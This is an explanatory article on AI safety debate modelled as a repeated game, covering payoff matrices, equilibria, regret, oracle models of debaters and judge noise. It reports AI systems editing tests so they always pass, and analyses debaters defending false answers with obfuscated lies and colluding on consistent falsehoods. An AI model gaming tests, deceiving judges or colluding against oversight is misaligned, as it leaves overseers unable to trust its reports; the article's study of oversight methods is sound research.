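# Modelling AI safety debate as a repeated game

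## How debate is meant to supervise AI, and the game theory needed here

AI safety debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over the answer to a question, and a weaker judge, usually a person, picks the winner. Developers then train the debaters on the judge's verdicts. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Some theorists have since modelled debate as a game that the same two players play many times, and studied what behaviour the players settle into and whether it is honest.

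Developers need such a method because of how they train current models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Scoring is easy when software can check the result, such as a numerical solution or a program that comes with tests. Otherwise, the scores come from people or from another AI model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes human labels as expensive and often out of date for a model that is still changing, and AI labels as brittle and uneven in quality.

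Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the example of an AI agent doing a research project in quantitative social science. The agent makes many decisions with several defensible options. It must also follow rules the task doesn't state, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then analysing only the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to grade the finished paper and code. Inaccurate grades do damage because training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well. For example, in slightly misconfigured programming environments, AI systems have often learnt to edit the tests so that they always pass. Researchers call the problem of giving accurate feedback under these conditions scalable oversight.

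A person can show an AI system how to do some tasks, and can recognise success at others they cannot do themselves, such as a robot's backflip. Irving and colleagues were concerned with tasks where a person cannot even recognise success, because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for them to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but that criticism might also be wrong, and so might a criticism of the criticism. Debate lets the exchange continue until the remaining disagreement is small enough for a person to settle.

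### The 2018 proposal

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. Nobody assigns them sides, so they may choose the same answer. They then alternate short statements, called turns, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. One complete debate is called a round. The reward is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so each debater does best by maximising its chance of winning. The model trains by self-play, improving by competing against itself, as AlphaZero did at Go. After training, users can skip the debate and read only the opening answer.

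*AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization* (Hazan, 2023), a talk by a Princeton computer scientist, gives the example of a person who asks which of two programs to use. Debater A recommends program A, and debater B recommends program B. Debater A says that program B has a security vulnerability and gives its location in the code. Debater B replies that the flaw matters only in a rare case and that program B is more efficient. Suppose debater A then answers that the rare case is an empty password, which any visitor can enter. The judge may know little about programming but can try an empty password, so the choice between two long programs now depends on one fact that the judge can check.

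In the version of debate that Irving and colleagues describe, a debater that switches arguments admits defeat, so debater B can't drop the point and raise a new complaint about program A without conceding. This rule keeps debates short. The full case for program A would cover every point and counterpoint about both programs, which form a tree with many branches, while a debate follows a single path through the tree. If two strong opponents choose the path, each looking for the other's weakest point, the result is evidence about the whole tree, just as a single game between strong Go players is evidence about which opening move was better.

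The proposal rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a debater that defends a false answer will tend to lose to an honest opponent, and training debaters to win will teach them honesty. Irving and colleagues treated whether it holds in any particular setting as an empirical question, and ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. An honest debater and a lying one each named a digit, then took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, an image classifier that could not otherwise see the image. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, and sided with the honest debater 88.9% of the time from six pixels that the debaters chose. The second figure fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to one false digit in advance. The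 test favoured the honest debater, because debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them, as they could in ordinary language.

Evidence from debates in natural language is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of one AI model argue opposite sides of claims about unfamiliar science and technology. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but weaker AI models showed no comparable gain as judges in most settings. Obfuscated arguments are a more basic threat to the central claim. These are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate, though both may know it exists. Li and colleagues describe them as a major obstacle for theoretical work on debate.

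### Debate as a game

Game theory provides terms for analysing how debaters will behave under such rewards. In a simplified version of the debate over the two programs, debater A can build its case on security or speed, and debater B can prepare mainly to answer on one or the other. A payoff matrix lists a player's reward for every pair of choices. Here, debater A's reward is its probability of winning the verdict, and the numbers are invented.

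| | B prepares on security | B prepares on speed |
|---|---|---|
| **A argues security** | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| **A argues speed** | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Debater B wins whenever debater A loses, so debater B's payoff in each cell is 1 minus the number shown. The two payoffs add up to 1, but the game still counts as zero-sum because subtracting a constant from every payoff changes nobody's incentives. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used this scheme to train a Google model in both roles of a debate. They sampled the AI judge's verdict eight times, and a debater that won six of the votes earned 0.75 while its opponent earned 0.25.

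A best response is the choice that gives a debater the highest payoff against the opponent's choice. If debater B prepares on security, debater A's best response is to argue speed, which raises A's payoff from 0.3 to 0.7. B's best response is then to prepare on speed, A's is to go back to security, and B's is to prepare on security again. One debater can always do better by switching, so no pair of fixed choices is stable.

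The players can end this cycle by using mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over arguments. Suppose debater A argues security a quarter of the time and speed the rest, while debater B prepares on each topic half the time. Each of debater A's arguments wins 60% of the time against debater B's mixture, so debater A cannot gain by changing. Debater A's mixture also wins 60% of the time whichever topic debater B prepares on, so debater B cannot gain either. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, a pair of independent strategies in which neither player can gain by changing alone.

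John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that every zero-sum game with finitely many choices has such an equilibrium. The theorem concerns two numbers: the highest average payoff that debater A can guarantee against any opponent, and the lowest ceiling that debater B can impose on debater A. With fixed choices the two numbers differ in the example. Debater A can guarantee only 0.5, by always arguing speed, and debater B can impose a ceiling of only 0.7, by always preparing on security. With mixed strategies both numbers are 0.6. Von Neumann proved that they always coincide once players may mix:

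$$\max_x \min_y \; x^\top M y \;=\; \min_y \max_x \; x^\top M y$$

Here *M* is the payoff matrix, *x* and *y* are the mixed strategies of debaters A and B, and the product is debater A's average payoff. Game theorists call the common number the value of the game.

The matrix entries describe the judge's verdicts, not which program is better. Equilibrium play therefore favours the truth only if the verdicts do, and the central claim enters the model through this condition.

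In a general-sum game, the players' payoffs need not offset, so both can gain or lose together. In the format that Elasky and colleagues tested, one debater proposes an answer, the other agrees or disagrees, and both can win or both can lose. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both were honest. But nobody has an independent measure of honesty on which to base the reward, so they warned that the debaters could collude on statements that are consistent with each other but false. General-sum games are also harder to analyse. A Nash equilibrium still exists, but different equilibria can give a player different payoffs. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, notes that, under standard assumptions about computation, no algorithm can find an equilibrium of every such two-player game in a reasonable time.

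### Repetition and regret

Developers train debaters over many debates, adjusting the model as they go. The model doesn't start at an equilibrium, so safety depends on where play settles. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline an argument that an AI research agent is safe to use inside a company. The first step is that training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game. Showing that equilibrium play is mostly honest helps only after that step is established. Play might also never settle. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, then lose the skill of exposing lies, after which one goes back to lying and wins for a while.

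A player's regret over a run of rounds is how much more the best single fixed choice would have earned against the same choices by the opponent. Suppose that over 100 rounds debater A always argued security, while debater B prepared on security in 60 rounds and on speed in 40. Debater A could expect 60 × 0.3 + 40 × 0.9 = 54 wins. Always arguing speed would have given an expected 60 × 0.7 + 40 × 0.5 = 62 wins, so debater A's regret is 8 wins, or 0.08 per round. A learning method has low regret if its regret per round shrinks towards zero as the rounds accumulate, whatever the opponent does. Hartline describes the absence of regret as a relaxed notion of rationality. A player can meet this standard without predicting the opponent or working out an equilibrium.

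Low regret is enough to reach equilibrium in zero-sum games, and the textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) uses it to prove the minimax theorem. Suppose debater A learns by a low-regret method, debater B plays a best response to A's mixed strategy in every round, and A's average payoff is *g*. Because B always replied as well as possible, no single strategy could have pushed A's average strategy below *g*, so A can guarantee at least *g* by playing that average strategy. A's regret is low, so no fixed argument would have earned much more than *g* against B's average strategy, and B can therefore use that strategy to hold A to only slightly more than *g*. The two bounds differ by at most A's regret per round, which shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

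Both players can also learn at once. Their strategies, averaged over all rounds, then form an approximate Nash equilibrium with an error no larger than the sum of their regrets per round. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026) restates this standard result. Play in any one round may still be far from equilibrium.

### Three questions about debate

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, first posed debate as a repeated game between players who try to keep their regret low. Hazan, one of the four authors, presented the same work in his talk. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, found very little earlier work on learning in debate and named only the 2023 paper and one from 2025 as close to their own.

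Debate differs from the two-by-two example mainly in size. A debater can say any sentence, and Hazan put the number of possible strategies at perhaps 2<sup>1000</sup>, far more than any computer could list. Standard low-regret methods keep a running score for every available choice, so they cannot run on a game this large.

Chen and colleagues therefore asked three questions. The first is whether a debater can keep its regret low efficiently, with computation that depends on the logarithm of the number of strategies (1,000, for example) rather than the number itself (2<sup>1000</sup>). The second is what an AI must be able to compute for that to work, and whether it is enough to find the best reply to everything the opponent has played so far. The third is which kinds of equilibrium such play reaches in zero-sum and non-zero-sum debates.

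## Writing debate down as a repeated game

Chen and colleagues turn debate into a matrix game by treating every possible text as a separate choice. In the first version of their paper, from December 2023, a text is a string of *n* bits, so each debater has *N* = 2<sup>*n*</sup> pure strategies (single texts that it plays with certainty). There are two payoff matrices, *A* for the first debater and *B* for the second, with an entry between 0 and 1 for every pair of texts. The debaters play *T* rounds, and every round has the same steps:

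1. Each debater picks a text, or draws one from a mixed strategy, before seeing the other's choice.
2. If the first debater submits text *i* and the second submits text *j*, they earn *A*(*i*, *j*) and *B*(*i*, *j*).
3. Both debaters see what happened and may change their strategies.

Every round uses the same matrices, and nothing argued in one round counts in the next, so only the debaters' learning carries over.

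Each text a debater could write is a strategy, so a debater who knows 200,000 words and writes 100 of them has 200,000<sup>100</sup> strategies. Since 200,000 is about 2<sup>17.6</sup>, this is about 2<sup>1760</sup>, which Chen and colleagues give as roughly 2<sup>1700</sup>. Most of these texts are gibberish, and Hazan pointed out that many sentences mean the same thing. But even if only one text in every 2<sup>1000</sup> made a distinct point, about 2<sup>700</sup> would remain. A debater cannot write down an arbitrary mixed strategy over so many texts, so Chen and colleagues allow only strategies that a debater can sample from quickly, such as a random choice from a short list.

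The judge is not a player in this game, because the matrices already contain the judge's reactions to every pair of texts. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) also recommends treating the judge as one of the settings that determine the rules and payoffs. This keeps the analysis to two players, but it assumes the judge doesn't change. If a judge learns after fifty rounds to distrust a certain trick, the payoff for that trick falls, and the debaters are no longer playing the same game.

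As in the two-program example, the matrices record which texts win, not which are true. Lechner and colleagues object that this approach assumes the equilibrium answer is correct.

### Single texts or whole debates

In the matrix model, each debater submits one text per round and cannot reply to the other's. Real debaters take turns, and the model can represent this in two ways.

One way to write debate as a repeated game is to treat each pair of turns as a round. Chen and colleagues came close to this in their experiments with language models, where each debater took up to five turns and the judge gave feedback after each pair. But a statement that works well as an opening usually works poorly as a fourth reply, so the payoffs change as the debate goes on. The rounds are therefore not independent and do not share a single payoff matrix.

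The other way is to treat the whole debate as the stage game, which the players repeat. A pure strategy is then a complete plan for what to say after anything the opponent might have said. As statements get longer, the number of plans grows much faster than the number of texts. If statements are 10 bits long, there are 1,024 possible statements. A plan for a single reply assigns one of 1,024 replies to each statement the opponent might make, so there are 1,024<sup>1,024</sup> = 2<sup>10,240</sup> plans. The logarithm of the number of strategies, which Chen and colleagues use to measure efficiency, is 10 for single texts and 10,240 for plans. With statements of *n* bits, it rises from *n* to *n* × 2<sup>*n*</sup>, so an algorithm that is efficient for texts may be impractical for plans.

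*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) also defines a strategy as a function from the question and the transcript so far to the next message. It limits each debater to a finite set of such functions, for example all language models of a given architecture and size. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters has at most 2<sup>16 billion</sup> settings, which is far more than the number of 100-word texts but far fewer than the number of all plans. This also matches what developers do, since training selects a model and the model then writes the texts. But the best available strategy is only the best within the set, so if no model of that size can find the flaw in a false argument, the equilibrium may favour that argument.

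### From alternating arguments to a small matrix

Kovařík and Carey describe a debate in more detail and then show how to simplify the description. The game begins with a randomly selected state of the world, which both debaters see along with the question. They choose answers simultaneously and then take turns to argue. The judge can run one experiment, which is an easy check of a single fact, like trying the empty password in the earlier example. The judge then divides a reward between the debaters, and the answer of the debater with the larger reward becomes the outcome. Unlike Chen and colleagues, Kovařík and Carey include a measure of how far each answer is from the truth, so they can calculate the error of a debate.

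Once both debaters have given their answers, the rest of the debate is a zero-sum game in which each player sees every earlier move, as in chess. Debaters who argue optimally can work out the value of this game for each pair of answers in advance. If a coin toss decides who argues first, neither debater has a built-in advantage, and the choice of answers becomes a symmetric matrix game. For a yes-or-no question, the matrix is two by two. If both debaters give the same answer, each gets 0. If the true answer scores *v* > 0 against the false one, giving it is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the opponent does.

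This reduction assumes that the debaters argue optimally. During training they make mistakes, which change the payoffs for each pair of answers, so the small matrix describes the end of a successful training run better than the earlier stages.

It also leaves open whether *v* is positive. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if every equilibrium produces a correct answer in every possible state of the world. They studied this in a toy version, feature debate, where a state is a list of features and each turn reveals one of them. Debaters cannot lie about a feature, because the judge could check it. The judge correctly updates a probability on each revealed feature but will hear only a fixed number of turns.

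If each debater has at least as many turns as there are relevant features, the debate is truth-promoting, because either debater alone can reveal all of them. With one turn too few, the worst-case error can be as large as possible, and for some questions the average error is one half. Suppose a claim is true only if ten features all equal 1, each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each debater has five turns. If all ten do equal 1, the honest debater can reveal five of them while the opponent reveals only irrelevant features, which raises the judge's belief in the claim to only 1 in 32.

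On other questions, the dishonest debater can benefit from stalling. They reveal an unlikely problem with the honest case, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal an equally unlikely fix. Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for such failures by reversing the order of argument. If the payoffs change a lot, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting.

These results depend partly on a naive judge. The judge in feature debate ignores that each debater selects its evidence, whereas a person might become suspicious of a debater who spent five turns on irrelevant features. However, real debaters can lie in ways that a judge cannot check, and feature debate excludes such lies.

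### The same question or a new one each round

Chen and colleagues' fixed matrices describe debaters arguing the same question in every round. This assumption matters because regret compares a debater's results with those of the best single text over all rounds. That standard is hard to meet when the question stays the same but very easy when it changes every round, since a text about an empty password is useless in a debate about immigration policy.

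Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging over questions. In their definition of a debate game, each player first selects a strategy. Chance then draws a question *x* from a distribution *μ*, and the first debater claims that the answer is yes or no. The two exchange messages, and a procedure called the verifier turns the transcript into a number *V* between −1 and 1. The first debater earns *V* and the second earns −*V*. The payoff for a pair of strategies *a* and *b* is the average over questions:

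$$M(a,b) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\!\left[V^{a,b}(x)\right]$$

This matrix stays the same when the question changes, because its rows and columns are ways of debating rather than texts. Adding 1 to every payoff and halving the result puts the payoffs on Chen and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1 without changing anyone's incentives. Each round now shows the outcome for only one question, so a debater needs many rounds to estimate an entry of the matrix.

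Averaging can hide rare failures. If a debater switches from honesty to a successful lie on one question in a hundred, its average payoff changes by at most 0.02 on the scale from −1 to 1. Developers could easily miss that change, and those questions might be the ones where a wrong answer does the most harm. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore count a protocol as successful if every equilibrium gives correct answers to almost all questions drawn from *μ*. Kovařík and Carey use a stricter standard, a correct answer in every state of the world, though they also define a version that holds only on average.

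Lechner and colleagues go further and let the environment pose any sequence of questions, even if they don't come from a fixed distribution. Their debaters also don't know how the judge decides, so the researchers measure success by the number of wrong answers instead of by whether play converges to an equilibrium.

### Verdicts, probabilities and shared rewards

A payoff between 0 and 1 can represent a verdict or the judge's confidence. Lechner and colleagues use yes-or-no verdicts and note that other researchers let the judge score how strongly the debate supports an answer. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the judge reported a probability for each debater's answer, and these probabilities were the debaters' rewards.

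A judge's probability gives a debater more information per round than a win or loss does. If an argument wins 60% of the time, a debater who sees only wins and losses needs about 100 rounds to distinguish it clearly from one that wins half the time. A judge who reports 0.6 conveys the same thing in one round, provided the number is accurate, which is a lot to require of a language model. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the judge's probabilities became more extreme only after the fifth and last pair of turns, when a prompt reminded it that it had to make a decision, so the numbers depended on the instructions as well as the arguments.

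The choice of reward can also change which argument is best for a debater. Suppose the judge votes for whichever side seems more likely to be right. One argument always brings the judge's confidence in the debater's side to 0.55. Another brings it to 0.95 in half of all debates and 0.45 in the rest. With the first argument, the debater wins every verdict, but the judge's average confidence is only 0.55. With the second, the debater wins half the verdicts, and the average is 0.70. A debater will therefore learn the first argument if rewarded for verdicts and the second if rewarded for probabilities.

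Chen and colleagues use two matrices because their theory also covers general-sum games. In ordinary debate *B*(*i*, *j*) = 1 − *A*(*i*, *j*), so one matrix is enough. In the first version of their paper, they also consider a general-sum "conversation game", which covers more situations, including cooperation, but also allows collusion. Kovařík and Carey warn that if both debaters are rewarded when both answers seem good, each has a reason to stay silent about the other's errors.

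A modeller can accidentally make the game non-zero-sum by letting the judge decline to choose and giving both debaters nothing when that happens. The payoffs then add up to 1 in some rounds and 0 in others, so both debaters have a reason to avoid an inconclusive debate, even if that makes the result less accurate.

### A game with three arguments

A small example shows how the judge's habits determine the equilibrium. Each debater chooses its own answer and can make an honest case for the true answer (H), tell a plain lie (L), or tell an obfuscated lie (O), whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate. The table gives invented numbers for the row debater's chance of winning. The column debater's chance is 1 minus the entry.

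| | H | L | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| **H** | 0.5 | 0.8 | *q* |
| **L** | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| **O** | 1 − *q* | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Two debaters who make the same kind of argument each win half the time. An honest argument usually beats a plain lie, and an obfuscated lie does somewhat better than a plain one. The unknown *q* is the probability that an honest argument beats an obfuscated lie.

If *q* = 0.6, the honest row is 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6. The obfuscated row is 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, and the plain-lie row is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. The honest row has the largest number in every column, so H is a dominant strategy. Both debaters play it, and (H, H) is the only equilibrium.

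If *q* = 0.4, the honest row becomes 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4, and the obfuscated row becomes 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. No strategy is dominant now, because H is still the best response to L. But O does better than L against every strategy, so neither debater plays L in equilibrium. Without L, O also does better than H, by 0.6 to 0.5 against an honest opponent and by 0.5 to 0.4 against an obfuscating one. The only equilibrium is therefore (O, O), in which both debaters defend false answers.

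The change comes at *q* = 0.5, where H and O are equally good and any mixture of the two is an equilibrium. The honest debater's large advantage over plain lies does not affect these results. Evidence that judges catch plain lies therefore only weakly supports the claim that debate rewards honesty, unless the evidence also covers the most effective lies available.

Both equilibria also give each debater a 50% chance of winning, so a developer who watched only the win rates during self-play couldn't tell the honest outcome from the dishonest one.

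### Whether repetition removes the judge's noise

Chen and colleagues' first version gives a reason for repeating the game. A single verdict may be wrong by chance, but this noise should average out over many independent rounds.

To test this, suppose that developers assign one debater to the true answer and the other to a false one, have them debate the same question many times, and accept the answer that wins most rounds. In the three-argument game, the debater assigned to the false answer would choose O, which wins with chance 1 − *q*, over L, which wins with chance 0.2. The honest debater therefore wins each round with chance *q*. If the rounds are independent, the binomial distribution gives its chance of winning the majority:

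| Honest debater's chance in each round | 1 round | 11 rounds | 101 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 25% | 2% |
| 0.8 on half the questions, 0.4 on the rest | 60% | 62% | 51% |

The first row is an instance of the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is independently right with the same probability above one half, a larger odd number of voters is more likely to reach the right majority, and the probability approaches 1 as the number grows (Mossel, 2020, *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*). The second row shows the same effect working against the truth, because repetition strengthens whatever bias the judge has. A judge who slightly prefers obfuscated lies becomes almost certain to choose them after 101 rounds.

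Learning strengthens the bias in a second way. When debaters can choose their answers and *q* is 0.4, they earn less by making the honest case than the obfuscated one, so training moves both of them away from the honest case. After enough rounds, neither debater makes it, so the judge can no longer side with it.

Near *q* = 0.5, there is little bias to strengthen, and the majority becomes sensitive to small disturbances. Mossel considers completely uninformed voters and a machine that records 1% of votes wrongly. By Mossel's formula for large electorates, these errors change the majority about 6.4% of the time. If a judge has almost no idea which side is right, a few recording errors can change the majority result of a long series of debates.

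The judge in the third row of the table is right 60% of the time overall but does much better on some questions than on others. Repetition makes the judge almost always right on the easy half of the questions and almost always wrong on the hard half. After 101 rounds the overall accuracy is 51%, lower than after a single debate. A judge's average accuracy is therefore not enough to predict whether repetition will help.

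Repeating a debate on the same question breaks the independence assumption, because an error in one round makes an error in the next more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* entry explains that votes can be correlated even if no voter influences another, because voters share evidence, concepts and surroundings. Conditioning on everything they share can restore independence, but some shared circumstances will be misleading, and voters in those circumstances are more often wrong than right. Repeated debates share the question, the judge and, once training has settled, the arguments.

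An AI judge's errors can be strongly correlated across repeated votes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked the same model several times which of two responses was better and took a majority vote. The correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for models in the Qwen3 family and about 0.7 for the MiniMax family, where 0 means no linear association and 1 means that the votes are right or wrong together. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Yang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that predicts majority accuracy from this correlation. If we apply it to the honest debater who wins 60% of rounds, with a correlation of 0.95, it predicts a majority accuracy of about 60% however many votes there are.

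Repeated debates may do better than repeated votes on one fixed pair of responses. If the debaters vary their arguments, they may expose a flaw in one round that the judge missed in another. But equilibrium play can consist of a single argument, as in both versions of the three-argument game, and then the rounds differ only in the judge's randomness.

Developers could instead use different judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, where independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong in about one case in eleven. Kohli summarises the correlation as an effective number of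 independent votes, which for *k* judges with average correlation *φ* is

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

With *k* = 9 and *φ* = 0.391, the formula gives nine judges the weight of 2.18 independent ones. It gives 101 judges with the same correlation the weight of about 2.5. The nine judges classified sentences and didn't hear debates, so the exact figures may not transfer. But the calculation that raised the honest debater's chance of winning from 60% to 98% needs 101 independent votes.

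## Modelling the players: AIs, unaided humans and humans with AI assistants

A payoff matrix records which texts win, but a debater still has to find those texts. Chen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of player by what each can compute.

An unaided human is modelled as an algorithm whose running time and memory grow at most polynomially with *n*, the length of a text in bits. For the 100-word texts described earlier, *n* is about 1,760, so *n*<sup>2</sup> is about 3 million and *n*<sup>3</sup> about 5.5 billion. A player limited to that many steps can compare many texts, but only a tiny fraction of the 2<sup>1760</sup> possible ones.

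In this model, an AI is an oracle, which in computer science means a device that answers a certain type of question in one step, however long the work would really take. The oracle searches all *N* texts for the one that does best against the opponent's past play.

A human with an AI assistant is the limited algorithm plus calls to the oracle. Chen and colleagues treat this player as formally equal to the AI. An AI player also needs some ordinary computation to keep records and decide what to ask its oracle, and the human can do that computation. The theory therefore has only two kinds of player, those with an oracle and those without.

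The oracle comes in three versions. Let *j*<sub>1</sub>, …, *j*<sub>*t*</sub> be the opponent's strategies so far, and let *S*(*i*) be the total that text *i* would have earned against them:

$$S(i) \;=\; \sum_{s=1}^{t} e_i^\top A\, j_s$$

Here *e*<sub>*i*</sub> is the strategy of always playing text *i*. A pure oracle returns an exact best response to past play, an approximate oracle returns any text within *δ* of the best total, and a smooth oracle adds a random number *r*(*i*) to each total before choosing:

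$$\text{pure: } \arg\max_i S(i) \qquad \text{approximate: any } i \text{ with } S(i) \ge \max_k S(k) - \delta \qquad \text{smooth: } \arg\max_i \,\{S(i) + r(i)\}$$

In the earlier example with 100 rounds, always arguing security would have won 54 rounds, and always arguing speed would have won 62. A pure oracle returns speed. An approximate oracle with *δ* = 10 may return either. A smooth oracle usually returns speed, but sometimes returns security if the noise is large enough.

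### Why exact best responses are not enough

A player who always makes the best response to past play is predictable. Suppose debater A does this in the two-by-two game, and debater B knows it. B can work out the same totals, predict A's topic and prepare on it. A then wins 30% of the rounds in which it argues security and 50% of those in which it argues speed. Each time B prepares on one topic, the other has the better total for A, so A alternates between the two and wins 40% of rounds on average. A would have won 60% by arguing either topic in every round against the same preparation, so its regret stays at 0.2 per round however long they play.

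With two arguments, A can escape by keeping a score for each and choosing at random with suitable probabilities. No player can keep 2<sup>1000</sup> scores, so a debater needs the oracle to replace them. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, proved that a pure oracle cannot do this efficiently for every game. In one step, their player can look up the payoff for any pair of choices or get an exact best response to any mixture of opposing choices. But in some games where the player has *N* choices, it still needs a total computing time of about √*N* to guarantee an average regret below one half, with payoffs between 0 and 1. Hazan and Koren also found an algorithm that matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. Without the oracle, the time is about *N*.

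Chen and colleagues restate this result as a lower bound of √*N* on regret, but the original theorem is about computing time. Regret over *T* rounds cannot exceed *T*, so a regret of √*N* is impossible in any run shorter than √*N* rounds.

In the proof, a few winning texts are hidden among many useless ones. For example, a million texts could be divided into 1,000 numbered blocks of 1,000, with one text in each block chosen at random to be strong. The player wins a round only if both sides play strong texts and the player's text comes from the same block as the opponent's or a later block. The opponent plays the strong text from block 1 in the first round, the one from block 2 in the second, and so on. The strong text from block 1,000 would win every round.

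After each round, the oracle may return the text that the opponent has just played. This is a correct best response, because it would have won every round so far, but it loses the next round, when the opponent moves up a block. Since the oracle never has to return a text that the player has not already seen, the player must search through the blocks to find a later strong text. Hazan and Koren show that to keep average regret below one half, the player must examine at least about √*N*/4 texts on average. That is 250 texts in this example and 2<sup>498</sup> if *N* is 2<sup>1000</sup>.

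A judge's reactions to real arguments probably look nothing like this. Hazan and Koren note that games with more structure, such as linear or convex payoffs, often have fast algorithms. Their bound rules out a guarantee that holds for every payoff matrix, but it does not determine how well best responses work in an actual debate.

### Why noise helps

In the game with hidden texts, every strong text from a later block has the same total as the one the opponent has just played. A smooth oracle breaks these ties at random, so it usually returns a text from a much later block, which keeps winning. Noise also makes a player harder to predict. When A's totals for security and speed are nearly equal, a small amount of noise can determine which one A chooses, and B has to prepare before seeing the choice.

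One kind of noise gives a simple formula for the resulting choice. To draw a number *G* from the Gumbel distribution, pick *U* uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute −ln(−ln *U*). If every text receives its own independent draw, multiplied by a scale *β*, then the probability that text *k* has the highest noisy total is

$$P\Big(\arg\max_i \{S(i)+\beta G_i\} = k\Big) \;=\; \frac{e^{S(k)/\beta}}{\sum_i e^{S(i)/\beta}}$$

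The right-hand side is the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) covers this identity and its variants.

The proof is short. Set *β* = 1. The probability that *G* is at most *x* is exp(−*e*<sup>−*x*</sup>). Text *k* wins with a noisy total of *x* if every other noisy total is below *x*. Multiplying the density for text *k* by the probabilities for all the others gives

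$$e^{S(k)-x}\,\exp\!\Big(-e^{-x}\sum_i e^{S(i)}\Big)$$

and integrating over *x* gives the softmax. Normally distributed noise has no comparable closed form, as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) points out.

The scale *β* sets how closely the choice follows past results. With totals of 62 for speed and 54 for security, security has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being chosen when *β* is 1, and a 31% chance when *β* is 10.

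For the million hidden texts and 1,000 rounds, the formula also gives a suitable noise scale of √(*T*/ln *N*), or about 8.5. For roughly the first 60 rounds, the noise outweighs the short record and the oracle mostly returns useless texts. By round 100, the player using this noisy oracle wins 98% of the time, but it loses more often near the end, when few later blocks remain. On average, it loses about 100 of the 1,000 rounds, while a player with the pure oracle can lose all of them.

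The table compares how computing time grows with *N* in the hardest games. It omits logarithmic factors in the first two rows and the dependence on the target regret in every row. The last row counts calls to the smooth oracle and relies on a learning method described in the next section.

| What the player can do | Growth with *N* | If *N* = 2<sup>1000</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| Look up payoffs | *N* | 2<sup>1000</sup> |
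| Look up payoffs and get exact best responses | √*N* | 2<sup>500</sup> |
| Get best responses to noisy totals | ln *N* | about 693 |

The smooth oracle is a much stronger assumption than it looks. It adds a separate random number to each of 2<sup>*n*</sup> texts, and Chen and colleagues count the whole call as one unit of time. In general, a player can't build a smooth oracle efficiently from a pure one, because that would let the player beat Hazan and Koren's bound.

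### Is a language model a smooth oracle?

Language models seem to have the noise built in already. A model gives a score to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. By the Gumbel identity, drawing a token from these probabilities is the same as adding Gumbel noise to each score and picking the token with the highest total. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses this equivalence to store the noise behind one piece of writing and reuse it with a changed input.

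The equivalence also holds for whole texts. A text's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so sampling at the standard temperature of 1 is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise to the log-probability of every possible text and choosing the text with the highest total, without having to list them all. Temperature divides the token scores before softmax. As it approaches 0, the model always picks the highest-scoring token and becomes predictable. Because temperature applies to each token separately, changing it from 1 does not exactly match changing *β* over whole texts.

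However, a smooth oracle chooses texts by their accumulated payoff, while a language model chooses them by its own scores. The two match only if the model's log-probability for each text equals *S*(*i*)/*β* plus a constant. With *β* = 10, for example, a text that would have won ten more rounds than another must be 2.7 times as likely. A model's ordinary scores reflect its training data and prompt, so unless training on the judge's verdicts has aligned them with payoffs, the noise varies the wording without making better arguments more likely.

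Some indirect evidence suggests a mismatch. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) found that models overestimate their chances of winning, even against a copy of themselves, where the chance must be 50%. But it measured the confidence that models report, which may differ from the scores behind their sampling.

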